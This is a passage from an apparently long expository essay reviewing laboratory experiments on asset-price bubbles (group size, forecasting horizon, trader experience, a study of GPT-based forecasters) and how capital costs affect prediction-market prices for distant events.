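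The bubbles lowered participants' earnings. Average forecasting earnings in the six bubble markets were between €0.77 and €2.14, out of a possible €25, so the experimenters gave each participant an extra €15 to compensate.

The small groups in that comparison took part years before the large ones, so other differences between the experiments may have affected the results. *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans, 2019) avoided part of this problem by running both group sizes under the same rules. It linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to form six markets of 92 to 104 people, and compared them with thirteen markets of six people. The asset's fundamental value was 66.

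| Outcome | Large groups (6) | Groups of six (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, or small swings | 3 | 5 |
| Peak of about 3 to 4 times fundamental value | 1 | 6 |
| Peak of more than 10 times fundamental value | 2 | 2 |

The average price was 139 in the large groups and 153 in the small ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only six large markets, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of group size, but it does show that a hundred forecasters are not enough to prevent a bubble.

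The errors in the large groups show why. In one stable market with 103 people, individual forecasts were often far off, but 98% of the average squared error came from disagreement between forecasters. Their mistakes cancelled out, so the average forecast was typically within about 3 points of the price. In one of the bubble markets, with 100 people, two thirds of the squared error came from error the whole group shared, and the average forecast was typically off by almost 130 points.

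In this experiment, each participant also had a 25% chance of seeing the message "Experts say the stock market is overvalued" whenever the price rose above three times fundamental value. During the first bubble, people who saw it for the first time raised their forecasts by 13 points on average, while those who didn't see it raised theirs by 50. The evidence for this difference is suggestive (p = 0.075).

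Six of the eight small markets where the warning appeared turned down before reaching the forecast limit, but only one of three large markets did. In the 2008 experiment, which had no warnings, five of six groups developed very large bubbles. The warnings probably helped in small groups, although this again compares experiments run years apart. People who saw the warning usually kept forecasting a rise. This was sensible if they expected most others to do the same, since their pay depended on the price and not on whether the experts were right.

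### Language models in the same markets

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) replaced the people in Heemeijer's asset and crop markets with language models. In each market, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast the price for 50 periods. The researchers told the models which kind of feedback the market had and asked them to write out their reasoning before each forecast. The models saw all past prices and, in some versions, their own reasoning from the last few periods.

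Prices followed broadly the same pattern as in the human experiments. In the crop markets they oscillated briefly and settled at fundamental value, while in the asset markets they approached it more slowly. To get this result, the researchers had to show the models at least three periods of their earlier reasoning and set the randomness of their answers high. Even then, the six copies used a narrower range of forecasting strategies than people did. Similar forecasters are less likely to cancel one another's errors, which is a concern for any pool made of copies of one model. The researchers collected the forecasts in March and April 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

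### Forecasts of outside events

In all these markets, the average forecast helps determine the number people are trying to predict. Forecasts of an outside event normally don't affect the event, so feedback strength is 0. Assenza and colleagues give the example of the weather, where a forecast doesn't change the probability of rain. If six people forecast 150 for such an event and the result is 125, they all miss by 25 and earn nothing under the pay formula above. A seventh who forecasts 125 earns full pay, whatever the others forecast.

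For most questions in a forecasting pool, sharing a mistaken forecast does not make it come true. Exceptions include a forecast of a bank failure that frightens depositors into withdrawing their money.

People can still share errors without feedback. Robert Bloomfield and Jeffrey Hales found that business students saw patterns in a random walk, a series that moves by an unpredictable step each time, and expected more reversals if they had just seen several. A whole panel could make this mistake, but the next observation would not shift toward their forecast and make it more accurate. Gerald Dwyer and colleagues, however, found no systematic bias when they asked people to forecast a random walk.

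The bubbles in learning-to-forecast experiments therefore carry over only where pay depends on what others forecast, as it does for traders who plan to resell an event contract and for panels paid by reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring also lacks the dividend that moves a laboratory price back toward its fundamental value. If everyone on a panel expects the others to answer 60%, each panelist earns the most by answering 60%, whether or not the evidence supports it.

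The size of the laboratory bubbles is a poor guide to how large bubbles in prediction markets can get, even when traders plan to resell. The laboratory asset had no date on which traders would be paid according to its fundamental value, and its price could rise to fifteen times that value. An event contract has a resolution date, and its price cannot exceed $1.

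## What a longer forecasting horizon changes

"Horizon" can mean either the time until an event contract pays out or how far ahead a participant looks when making a forecast or deciding what to pay. A contract on an event in 2035 pays in 2035, whoever holds it. But someone who plans to sell it next week needs a forecast of next week's price, and can trade the contract without any opinion about 2035.

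Experimenters have varied both how far ahead people forecast and when the asset pays out, and their results seem to conflict. Prices were usually more stable when people forecast further ahead. But bubbles appeared when the asset paid out later, at least in markets where traders kept receiving new cash.

### Forecasting one period or ten

Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?*, varied how far ahead people forecast while keeping the asset the same. Their learning-to-forecast experiment had 240 participants in 24 groups of ten. The asset was a "chicken" that laid a fixed number of eggs each period, and participants used eggs both as money and as the good they consumed. Each period, bird flu had a 5% chance of killing all the chickens and ending the market.

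An egg due next period is therefore worth 0.95 eggs today, which makes the discount factor 0.95. A chicken that lays 3 eggs per period has a fundamental value of 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57 eggs. Participants knew the number of eggs and the risk of flu, but the experimenters did not tell them this value.

Each participant kept the same task throughout. Short-horizon participants forecast the next period's price, while long-horizon participants forecast the average price over the next ten periods. A computer then traded chickens for them. There were six groups for each of four mixes of participants: all short-horizon, seven short and three long, five of each, and all long-horizon.

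A perfect forecast earned 1,100 points, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing. At the end of each market, participants received either their forecasting points or points for the eggs they had consumed, chosen at random. Most groups then started again with new chickens that laid a different number of eggs. The groups played 63 markets in total, each lasting 20 to 60 periods.

### Why feedback falls with the horizon

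People who look further ahead expect to get more of an asset's value from dividends and less from resale. If the owner of a chicken trading at its fundamental value plans to keep it for one period, the eggs make up 5% of that value and the resale price makes up 95%. Over ten periods, the eggs make up 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Because the number of eggs is fixed, an error in forecasting the resale price then has less effect on the chicken's estimated value.

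The computerised traders in this experiment could also buy and sell along the way, which makes the exact formula more complicated. If everyone looks T periods ahead and the discount factor is β,

feedback strength = (1 − β) × T × βᵀ / (1 − βᵀ)

With β = 0.95, this gives 0.95 for one period and 0.746 for ten.

Suppose a chicken is worth 57 and everyone forecasts 77. If they all forecast one period ahead, the price is 76. If they keep repeating that forecast, they miss by only 1 each time and earn 1,078 points. If they all forecast the ten-period average instead, the price is about 72, so they miss by 5 and earn only about 520 points.

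Prices should also return to fundamental value faster. If people use adaptive expectations and move a fraction γ of the way toward the latest price, the share of the gap that closes each period is

γ × (1 − feedback strength)

With γ = 0.5, the four mixes compare as follows:

| Forecasters | Feedback strength | Gap closed per period | Periods to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.95 | 2.5% | 27 |
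| 7 short, 3 long | 0.86 | 7.0% | 10 |
| 5 short, 5 long | 0.82 | 9.1% | 7 |
| All long | 0.75 | 12.7% | 5 |

Adding three long-horizon forecasters produces almost half of the total fall in feedback. Each has more influence than a short-horizon forecaster because the computer adjusts a long-horizon trader's holdings about 1.8 times as much when the price changes.

### What happened to prices

Large bubbles and crashes formed in some of the all-short groups. In one market where chickens were worth 76, a participant's forecast hit a hidden limit of 1,000. On average, prices in the all-short groups were 56 percentage points further from fundamental value than prices in the all-long groups. Including three long-horizon forecasters in a group reduced that gap by 45 points. The half-and-half groups did about as well as the all-long groups.

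Many markets ended before their prices had settled, so the researchers also estimated where each price was heading. In the supplement to their paper, Evans and colleagues list these estimates for every market, and they give a more mixed picture:

| Forecasters | Markets | Median distance from fundamental value | Markets heading for a price more than 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 18 | 28% | 7 |
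| 7 short, 3 long | 18 | 26% | 3 |
| 5 short, 5 long | 13 | 14% | 2 |
| All long | 14 | 13% | 0 |

Three long-horizon forecasters got rid of the most extreme prices but hardly changed the typical market. With five, the typical error was about half as large. Even then, one group had two markets heading for prices more than 90% too high.

In these results, "convergence" mostly means that prices moved toward fundamental value, even if they didn't reach it. By that standard, all but one of the all-long markets converged, but fewer than half of the all-short ones did. Only 11 of the 63 markets passed a stricter test, which required the estimated final price to be statistically indistinguishable from fundamental value. The stricter test isn't a good guide to accuracy, because a market can pass it more easily when the estimate is imprecise. One market passed with an estimated final price 18% too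 high, while another with a more precise estimate failed at only 3.5% too high.

The statistical tests also make the differences between mixes look more certain than they are. Evans and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of the differences in mispricing. With only six independent groups on each side, the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.002, so they must have counted several observations from the same group separately. The difference between all-short and all-long groups is still large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the two mixed treatments is less secure.

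Unlike the bubbles in the 2008 experiment, nearly all of these ended without anyone reaching the limit on forecasts. The way participants earned points may have helped end them, because some forecasts were partly trading decisions. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to lower the price because they were earning little during a bubble, and a few had submitted low forecasts so that the computer would sell their chickens.

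### How disagreement kept groups off a wrong price

Long-horizon participants disagreed more with each other. In the half-and-half groups, the standard deviation of their forecasts averaged 16.3% of the mean forecast, compared with 5.7% for short-horizon participants. For a mean forecast of 57 eggs, the standard deviations would be about 9 and 3 eggs.

As in the earlier experiments, people who forecast one period ahead earn nearly full points if they all agree on a wrong price. But if their forecasts are 9 eggs apart, many of them miss the price by more than 7 eggs and earn nothing, so they have a reason to forecast differently.

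Past prices often led people to agree on the wrong price. Between the second and third markets, the number of eggs per chicken fell from 4 to 1, and fundamental value fell from 76 to 19. One all-short group started its third market about 165% too high and was heading for a price 139% too high. An all-long group started 163% too high but was heading for a price only 18% too high. Across all the markets, the correlation between a market's estimated starting price and the average price late in the previous market was 0.66. Old prices strongly affected where the price ended up when short-horizon forecasters dominated, but had little effect in the other two mixes.

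Disagreement alone does not correct a price, because the price depends on the average forecast. Ten forecasts scattered evenly around 77 have the same average as ten forecasts of exactly 77. People must also respond differently to what they see. Trend-following fitted the forecasts of 56% of the short-horizon participants, while adaptive expectations fitted those of more than a third of the long-horizon participants.

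This difference also appeared within the mixed groups, where everyone saw the same prices, so the forecasting task itself seems to have changed how people thought about the market. It's hard to say how much of the calming effect came from this change and how much from weaker feedback, because a longer horizon brought both.

Repeated play did not reduce the errors. One all-short group played five markets, and its estimated final prices were 27% too high, 29% too low, 55% too high, 12% too low and 122% too high. Errors also grew in one all-long group, whose estimated final prices were 1% too low, 8% too low and 25% too high. The experimenters had made learning difficult by changing the fundamental value for each market. Participants in the all-short groups also earned about as much as those in other groups, so they had little financial reason to change their approach.

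### Looking two or three periods ahead

*Asset price volatility and investment horizons* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2022) found that a smaller change in horizon also had some effect. In the experiment, 35 groups of six people forecast the price one, two or three periods ahead. The asset's fundamental value was 60. The pricing rule was the same as in the earlier experiments, except that each investor planned to hold the asset for H periods, which makes the feedback strength 1/(1 + r)ᴴ.

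At 5% interest, feedback strength is 0.95 for a one-period horizon, 0.91 for two periods and 0.86 for three. To separate the effect of the horizon from that of the feedback, the researchers added a treatment with a three-period horizon and 1.6% interest, which restores feedback strength to 0.95. They also lowered the dividend to keep the fundamental value at 60.

Participants also saw ten earlier prices before they began. Some groups saw a calm history, with prices between 56 and 60, and others saw larger swings, between about 45 and 67. All ten groups with the calm history had fairly stable prices at every horizon. The groups that saw larger swings had more varied results:

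| Horizon | Feedback strength | Groups | Lasting oscillations | Prices repeatedly above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 periods | 0.91 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 periods | 0.86 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 periods, lower interest | 0.95 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Anufriev and colleagues had expected longer horizons to make prices less stable. Someone who thinks a price will keep rising should add more to the latest price when forecasting three periods ahead than when forecasting one. Instead, participants added less the further ahead they forecast. After a rise of 10 points, the average one-period forecast was about 8 points above the latest known price, the two-period forecast was about 6 points above it, and the three-period forecast was barely above it (2.4 points in the lower-interest treatment).

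Disagreement again seems to have made large bubbles harder to sustain, because people whose forecasts are far off have less reason to keep following a price rise. The three one-period groups with large bubbles averaged between 383 and 910 points per forecast, out of a possible 1,300. The five two-period groups had much smaller price swings but averaged only 150 to 414 points, because their members disagreed more.

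The lower-interest treatment is the best evidence that looking further ahead can matter even when feedback is equally strong, but it had only six groups. All three large bubbles occurred in the eight one-period groups. If the horizon made no difference, this would happen by chance about 15% of the time when comparing those eight groups with the six lower-interest groups. The figure is about 2% when comparing them with all 17 longer-horizon groups, but 11 of those 17 also had weaker feedback. Most of the paper's own comparisons of price volatility between horizons were not statistically significant, and horizons of two and three periods did not show a steady trend.

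### When the payoff is far away

Hirota and Sunder's *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors* (2007) compares sessions in which investors held an asset until it matured with sessions in which they left earlier. When investors held the asset to maturity and collected its dividends, prices converged to fundamental value. When they left earlier, they received the market price instead, and prices lost their connection to the dividends and could settle almost anywhere.

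Hirota and Sunder found that the investors who left early tended to form expectations by reasoning forward from the present instead of backward from the payoff. This fits the result with the chickens, since in both experiments prices went wrong when participants didn't look far enough ahead to consider what the asset would eventually pay.

Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2017), in *Cash inflow and trading horizon in asset markets*, seem to have found the opposite. In 36 laboratory markets, bubbles and crashes occurred when a long trading horizon was combined with an inflow of cash, but not when the horizon was shorter or no cash was added. But "horizon" here means the time until the asset matures, and a later maturity does not make anyone look further ahead. According to Anufriev and colleagues, the asset paid a single dividend at maturity, and Razen and his co-authors thought that delaying the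 dividend had made it less salient to traders.

The results are compatible if people think less about a payoff the further away it is. A long wait then leaves more time to trade on what others will pay, while a task that makes people think further ahead counteracts this. The explanation is reasonable, but these experiments do not test it directly. A direct test would vary both the maturity date and how far ahead participants look in the same kind of market.

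The role of cash has more support. Kirchler, Bonn and colleagues (2015), in *The "inflow-effect"*, found strong overpricing in almost all of 30 markets where new traders and new cash arrived together, even when everyone had full information about the asset's value. In Razen and colleagues' markets, participants' beliefs about fundamental value rose and fell with the bubble, although the value was constant. At least some participants therefore seem to have believed the inflated prices, rather than knowingly buying an overpriced asset to resell.

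A contract on a distant event resembles the asset with a single late payment, since it pays nothing before resolution. A trader who requires a 5% annual return and plans to sell after a week will pay about 99.9% of the price he expects then. If everyone trades this way, feedback strength is about 0.999, which is higher than in any of these laboratory markets. A trader who will hold the contract until resolution doesn't need to forecast next week's price, so feedback through him is 0.

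A 2035 contract could therefore have a stable price if enough of the money comes from people thinking about 2035. In the chicken markets, having half the participants look ahead was usually enough to prevent large errors, but the experimenters assigned them that task. Traders in a prediction market choose their own horizon, and those who choose 2035 must leave their money tied up until then.

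## Whether experience brings prices back to fundamentals

When the same people trade the same laboratory asset again, the bubble usually shrinks, and by the third session it is often gone. Lei, Noussair and Plott reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found that repetition reliably eliminated bubbles once traders had traded in at least two earlier sessions of the same kind of market.

Traders outside the laboratory never face exactly the same market twice, so it matters what they learn from each one. Learning how to value an asset should help them in the next market, but learning only when the last crash came may be of little use once anything changes.

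### Playing the same market again

Smith, Suchanek and Williams found in 1988 that prices stayed close to fundamental value when all traders in the market had enough experience. Huber and colleagues replicated this result in 2024, as part of a large retest of 17 claims about experimental asset markets, finding much less overpricing the second time a group traded. FORRT's *Thar She Blows* page, part of a catalogue of replication studies, lists it as a successful replication.

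In *Traders' Expectations in Asset Markets* (2007), Ernan Haruvy, Yaron Lahav and Charles Noussair had groups trade a 15-period asset repeatedly and asked each trader to predict prices for the remaining periods. Most first-time traders did not foresee the crash. Experienced traders expected a crash, but typically later than it happened, because they based their forecasts largely on earlier markets. Prices therefore converged to fundamental value before traders' forecasts did.

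This suggests that a bubble can disappear without anyone learning what the asset is worth. Suppose the price crashes in period 12 of the first market. In the second market, people who remember this plan to sell by period 11, so the price falls then. In the third, they plan to sell by period 10. Each round leaves less time for a boom, and buyers who expect to resell have less reason to pay a high price. The process depends on people playing the same market again, since they have learned only when the last crash happened.

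Some people also seem to learn about value. CFA Institute (2014) summarises an experiment in which overlapping generations of investors entered and left a market for an asset with a steadily falling value. The experimenters taught all participants how to calculate this value and checked that they understood it. Participants still tied their price forecasts to past prices, but the more experienced generations relied more on fundamental value, an effect that training alone did not have.

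### Veterans and newcomers

Most of these experiments used groups where either everyone or nobody had experience. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003), in *Bubbles and Experience*, asked how many experienced traders a market needs. They ran ten sessions, each with six students trading an asset that lasted ten periods. Each period, a share paid 0 or 20 cents with equal probability, so its expected value was $1 at the start and fell by 10 cents after each payment.

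Each group played three rounds together. Before the fourth, the researchers replaced some members with people who had spent the past hour in another room doing a crossword. They replaced two of the six members in five sessions and four in the other five. When they presented the study at a conference, they first asked the audience to guess the outcome. Nearly all of the roughly thirty people who answered expected bubbles in both kinds of group.

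The veterans did better than that. Dufwenberg and his co-authors scored how closely prices followed fundamental value from 0 to 1 (a perfect fit). Across the ten sessions, the median score was 0.19 in round 1, 0.77 in round 3 and 0.90 in round 4, after the newcomers had arrived. Fit improved between the first and last rounds in eight of the ten sessions. The p-value was 0.063 for each kind of group, about the lowest possible with five sessions when one of them moves in the opposite direction.

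Dufwenberg and colleagues' conclusion that bubbles do not occur in mixed markets is too strong. In three of the ten sessions, the fit in round 4 was below 0.12. The newcomers probably did not cause this, because the same three groups also had the worst fit in round 3, when everyone was a veteran. These groups had already failed to learn from repetition. In one of them, prices rose over the ten periods while the value fell, and the researchers suspect that some participants did not understand the market.

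It is a little surprising that two veterans out of six were enough. In the earlier experiment, graduate students who had read the 1988 paper made up a quarter to a third of the market and could not stop a bubble among first-timers. One possible reason for the difference is that the veterans influenced the prices other traders offered. A veteran made the first offer of round 4 in all ten sessions, and traders in these markets tend to be guided by recent prices. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how long the asset lasted, so this explanation is a guess.

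The veterans also profited from knowing better than the newcomers, and the gains came within twenty minutes. The expected payoff in each round was $8. With four veterans in the market, they averaged $8.53 and the newcomers $6.45. With only two, they averaged $9.10 and the newcomers $6.97. Trading also increased, from about 84 trades in round 3 to 135 in round 4 when four newcomers joined.

Newcomers do more harm if they keep arriving. *Bubbles and Experience: An Experiment with a Steady Inflow of New Traders*, a later paper, replaced one third or two thirds of the traders in every round, and bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third. The results probably conflict because Dufwenberg's veterans had three full rounds together before anyone new arrived, while the groups with a steady inflow never settled. Bubbles in those groups may also have shrunk modestly, but not enough to be statistically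 significant.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Between 2005 and 2008, Chinese investors bid up the prices of certain warrants, which give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu suggest that investors failed to learn because new, naive buyers kept entering the market.

### When the market changes

Bubbles can also form among experienced traders without any newcomers. In *Thar She Blows* (Hussam, Porter and Smith, 2008), traders repeated the same market until prices settled near fundamental value. The experimenters then gave the same traders much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, and a bubble formed again.

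If the traders had learned a general method for valuing an asset, they could have used it on the new dividends. Their relapse suggests they had mostly learned how prices behaved in the old market. But extra cash makes this harder to judge, because a few people who overpay can move the price further, even if everyone else has learned to value the asset correctly.

In some of the 28 new sessions Hussam and colleagues ran, groups played the more difficult market from the beginning and then repeated it. Experience helped there too, but bubbles still occasionally appeared in the third session. The researchers conclude that experience ends bubbles only if the market stays the same and its features stay within certain limits. This fits the results from the chicken markets of Evans and colleagues, where fundamental value changed for each new market and repeated play did not reduce the errors.

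Some evidence suggests that the timing of practice affects whether its lessons carry over. One set of experiments compared groups that played three markets in a single session with groups that played them a week apart. Spacing made no difference in the first two markets, and there was only weak evidence that it helped in the third. But when the researchers mixed people into new groups and gave them a different asset, those whose earlier markets had been a week apart produced smaller bubbles. This result was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

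### Three rounds with an uncertain end

In most of the experiments where repetition brought prices back to fundamentals, traders knew when the market would close. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber told participants only that each round would last between 25 and 40 periods, then stopped the three rounds after 28, 32 and 26. The 294 participants, mostly economics students, stayed in the same groups of six throughout.

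Half of the experiment was the learning-to-forecast market described earlier. In the other half, people traded shares themselves, with the same interest rate, dividend and fundamental value of 125. Each trader started with three shares and 5,500 points. Every period, traders submitted bids and offers, and the computer used them to calculate a single price. When the round stopped, the experimenters bought back every share for 125.

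Groups also differed in when they were told this buyout price. Some were told in the instructions that it was 125, some at the end of the first round, and some only after the experiment. All of them had enough information to calculate it.

The following average prices are from the 2018 working paper. A round counts as having a bubble if its average price was at least twice the fundamental value, a demanding standard.

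| When people learned the value of 125 | Average price in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Markets with a bubble in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading: not until the end | 705, 717, 684 | 9, 8, 8 (of 9) |
| Trading: after round 1 | 552, 564, 448 | 7, 6, 6 (of 7) |
| Trading: before the start | 583, 540, 500 | 9, 8, 6 (of 9) |
| Forecasting: not until the end | 376, 459, 441 | 6, 8, 8 (of 8) |
| Forecasting: after round 1 | 471, 440, 478 | 7, 7, 7 (of 7) |
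| Forecasting: before the start | 475, 481, 474 | 8, 9, 9 (of 9) |

By the third round, 20 of the 25 trading markets and all 24 forecasting markets had a bubble. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's 2021 article describes the same treatments and also concludes that sizable bubbles persisted.

Even traders who knew from the start that they would get 125 for each share paid an average of 500 in round 3. A share earned 5 points per period, while 500 points in the bank would have earned 20. Buying made sense only for someone who expected to sell to another trader in time. The uncertain end made this easier to expect, because in period 10 at least 15 more periods always remained.

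The trading groups that knew the fundamental value may have been learning slowly. Over three rounds, the average price fell by 83 points in groups that knew the value from the start and by 104 points in groups that found it out after the first round. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the trends continued, which is a big assumption, the average price would fall below twice fundamental value after roughly ten rounds in the groups that knew from the start and seven in the others.

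These averages may also understate what the traders learned. They include only periods in which somebody traded, and in some markets trading stopped after a crash. If experienced traders refuse to buy at 500 and nobody accepts less, the market has no price that period, so the average doesn't reflect their refusal.

Knowing the fundamental value of 125 made no visible difference in the forecasting markets, perhaps because forecasters earned points only for predicting prices and the fundamental value did not affect their pay.

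Participants did learn something, because bubbles came earlier in later rounds. In the forecasting groups that knew the value from the start, the average price in the first half of the round was 70% of the whole-round average in round 1, 129% in round 2 and 138% in round 3. The trading markets changed in the same direction but by less. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2022), in *Investor experience and information do not discourage asset price bubbles*, explain this with a model in which naive investors follow trends and sophisticated investors take them into account. Someone who has seen a price climb to several times its value, and expects others to remember it, has good reason to forecast a rise right away.

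Under a fixed end date, this kind of learning seems to shrink the bubble, because people who expect a crash sell before it and the time left for a boom runs out. With an uncertain end, the boom can come earlier without getting smaller. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber suspect that the uncertain end, perhaps together with the longer rounds, kept traders from learning. They did not run a version with a known end for comparison, so their experiment can't confirm this. A related experiment by Tomoki Hoshihata and colleagues, with 100 periods and a known end, also produced long, flat bubbles, but all of them burst or deflated before the market closed.

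Extra cash may also have helped keep bubbles going in the trading markets, as it brought them back in the experiment by Hussam and colleagues. The six traders in each market had 33,000 points in cash, nearly fifteen times the 2,250 points that the 18 shares were worth. In Dufwenberg's markets, the shares and the cash were each worth $24 at the start, although the balance shifted toward cash as the shares paid dividends. Cash can't explain the results in the forecasting markets, where participants had none to spend.

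### A hundred and fifty periods in one market

Three rounds may be too few. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) ran learning-to-forecast markets for about 150 periods, three times as long as usual. The experiment had 186 participants in 31 groups of six, and the fundamental value was 126.4. Robot traders pulled the price gently toward this value, but they made up less than 5% of the market even when the price was twice the fundamental value.

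The researchers also varied the time allowed for each forecast. Twelve groups had 25 seconds, about as long as participants took in earlier experiments, and nineteen had six seconds. Nine of the six-second groups also had to press a button to submit each forecast, so that a half-typed number would not count. The table compares an early stretch of the market with a late one. In the trend-following columns, 0.95 means the group's average forecast added 9.5 points after a rise of 10.

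| Groups | Typical distance from fundamental value, periods 11–50 | Periods 106–145 | Trend-following, periods 11–50 | Periods 106–145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 80% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 6 seconds | 24% | 16% | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 6 seconds, with button | 14% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.39 |

All figures are medians across markets. In the unhurried groups, prices moved closer to fundamental value in ten of twelve markets, and price swings shrank in eleven. This is the best evidence that learning can end a bubble in a learning-to-forecast market. The incentive to forecast accurately was strong, because a forecast that missed by 1 point earned half as much as a perfect one.

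Anufriev and colleagues describe prices as tending to converge to fundamental value in the long run, but most of these markets had not yet converged. In periods 106 to 145, prices were typically within 10% of fundamental value in only three of the twelve markets, and more than 50% off in five. In one market, the price had settled at around 240, nearly twice the fundamental value, and stayed there for about 60 periods. In the worst case, a single participant kept entering either 1 or 10,000, so that market provides little evidence about learning.

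In at least two of the unhurried markets, the swings also returned after prices had apparently settled. Anufriev and two other co-authors had seen the same pattern in a 2,000-period computer simulation, where long calm stretches gave way to sudden volatility. When Yaron Lahav had people trade an asset for 200 periods, bubbles kept forming until the end.

At first the hurried groups had no time to look for patterns, and many of them just repeated the last price they had seen, which kept the market calm. As they got used to the pace, they learned the less useful habit of following trends. By the end, the groups without a button were extending price changes more strongly than the unhurried groups, and bubbles had appeared in some markets that started out stable. Their typical mispricing did not increase, but it did not fall significantly either.

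Practice improved forecasts in one setting and introduced a harmful habit in another. People were responding to prices both times. Those who had lost money by following trends followed them less, while those who had not yet been through a bubble found that doing so often works for a few periods.

### Professionals and private information

Professional traders have far more practice than students, though in other markets. The share dealers and executives in the early experiments did no better than students. In later experiments, finance professionals did better. When the experimenters supplied a lot of cash, the professionals' markets still had bubbles, but their prices were closer to fundamental value than those in student markets. Professionals also steadied prices when they traded alongside students.

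The later experiments are better evidence because they compared many more markets. They don't show that professional experience was the cause, since people who choose a career in finance may differ from students in other ways. But they suggest that some skills carry over from one market to another, although the relapse in the experiment by Hussam and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

In all of these markets, everyone had the same information about the asset. But forecasting pools are mostly useful when people know different things and the price has to combine what they know. Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm tested whether experience helps prices do this in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market* (1990). They gave traders different clues about what an asset would pay and looked at whether its price reached the level expected if everyone had seen all the clues.

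Prices returned to fundamentals only when traders both had experience and knew what the asset would pay each of the others in every possible case. A trader who doesn't know the others' payoffs can't tell whether someone is buying because they have good information or because the asset pays them more, and more practice doesn't resolve this.

An event contract meets the second condition automatically because it pays every holder the same $1, which is one reason prediction markets should be easier to learn than many others. According to Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, prices in an experiment by Matthias Sutter and colleagues improved by the third round and were especially accurate when some traders had better information than others. Unequal information therefore need not prevent learning, at least when the market repeats and closes on schedule.

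### What a distant event can teach

Learning worked best when people played an identical market several times, knew when it would close, and saw the asset pay out soon after trading it. A contract on whether something will happen by the end of 2035 only partly meets the second condition and doesn't meet the other two.

The 2035 contract does have a known end, since no trader can resell it after 31 December 2035. But in Dufwenberg's experiment the end was never more than about twenty minutes away, so every trader had to plan for it. For a trader who buys the 2035 contract in 2026 and means to sell within a month, the end date is too far off to limit the price. That trader is more like someone in period 10 of a market that will last at least until period 25.

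The contract also can't repeat. Later questions concern other events, with different evidence and often different traders. Someone who overestimated the chance of one treaty may learn to be more careful about treaties in general, but they can't use the old contract's price path to time their sales in the new one. Timing sales this way seems to be much of what people learned from repetition in the laboratory.

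The greatest difficulty is the lack of feedback. If the contract opens in January 2026, its traders will see about 3,650 daily prices but only one outcome, which will be weak evidence of whether the price was right. Suppose the contract traded at $0.60 and the event did not happen. Someone who had put the event's chance at 30% gave this result a 70% probability, while someone who agreed with the market gave it 40%. The result therefore favours the first view by only 7 to 4.

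Forecasters would need many such results to tell whether the prices were right. If twenty unrelated contracts all traded at $0.60, about twelve should pay out if the prices were right, and about six if the true chance was 30%. Twenty results are usually enough to tell these two cases apart. Forecasters can collect that many in a few months from questions that resolve quickly, and scored forecasts on such questions can teach them much about their own errors. With ten-year questions, they would have to wait ten years even if they asked all twenty at once.

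A market for distant events may still benefit from traders with experience in shorter-term markets. They know how contracts work and may have learned to distrust a price that rises without news. In Dufwenberg's markets, two experienced traders out of six were enough, but they knew the asset would pay out within minutes. On a 2035 contract, experienced traders would have to wait years to be proved right, and newcomers would keep arriving while they waited.

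Until then, the traders' only regular feedback comes from the price. Each day they can see whether yesterday's rise continued and adjust their trading. In the hurried forecasting groups, this kind of feedback taught people to follow trends.

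## How prediction markets price distant events

A known final payoff should keep an event contract's price close to the event's probability, because anyone who thinks "yes" is overpriced can buy "no" and wait. If "yes" trades at $0.60 on an event with a 30% chance, someone who buys "no" for $0.40 expects to make 75%.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 40 cents, when the event's true probability is 70%. A buyer's expected gain is 75% whether the contract resolves next week or in ten years. Over five years that is about 11.8% a year, and over ten years 5.8%, with a 30% chance of losing everything. Traders would rush to correct a 30-point error in a contract that ends next week, but in a ten-year contract the same error pays only a little more than a safe bond.

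### The cost of tying up money

Capital cost is the return that traders give up while their money is in a contract. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for $0.50 and believes it is worth $0.60, so she expects a return of 20%. If the contract resolves in five years, a bond paying 4% a year would earn her 21.7% over the same period, at much lower risk. She therefore doesn't buy, and the price remains at $0.50 even if she is right. At 4%, the bond earns more than the contract whenever resolution is more than about four years and eight months away. If she expects 10% a year from shares, the limit is just under two years.

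Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, work out when traders stay out in general. They assume that traders are indifferent to risk and hold their contracts until resolution. Let b be the amount that $1 invested elsewhere would grow to by then. A trader who believes the probability is q, and who faces a price p, buys "yes" only if q is greater than p × b, and buys "no" only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p) × b. The trader therefore does nothing when

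q / b < p < 1 − (1 − q) / b

The table applies this formula to traders who could earn 4% a year elsewhere. It gives the range of "yes" prices, in cents, at which they would buy neither contract.

| Time to resolution | Believes 5% | Believes 30% | Believes 50% | Believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5–9 | 29–33 | 48–52 | 77–81 |
| 2 years | 5–12 | 28–35 | 46–54 | 74–82 |
| 5 years | 4–22 | 25–42 | 41–59 | 66–84 |
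| 10 years | 3–36 | 20–53 | 34–66 | 54–86 |

Someone who gives an event a 5% chance has no reason to bet against it on a ten-year contract until "yes" costs more than 36 cents.

### Why prices lean toward 50%

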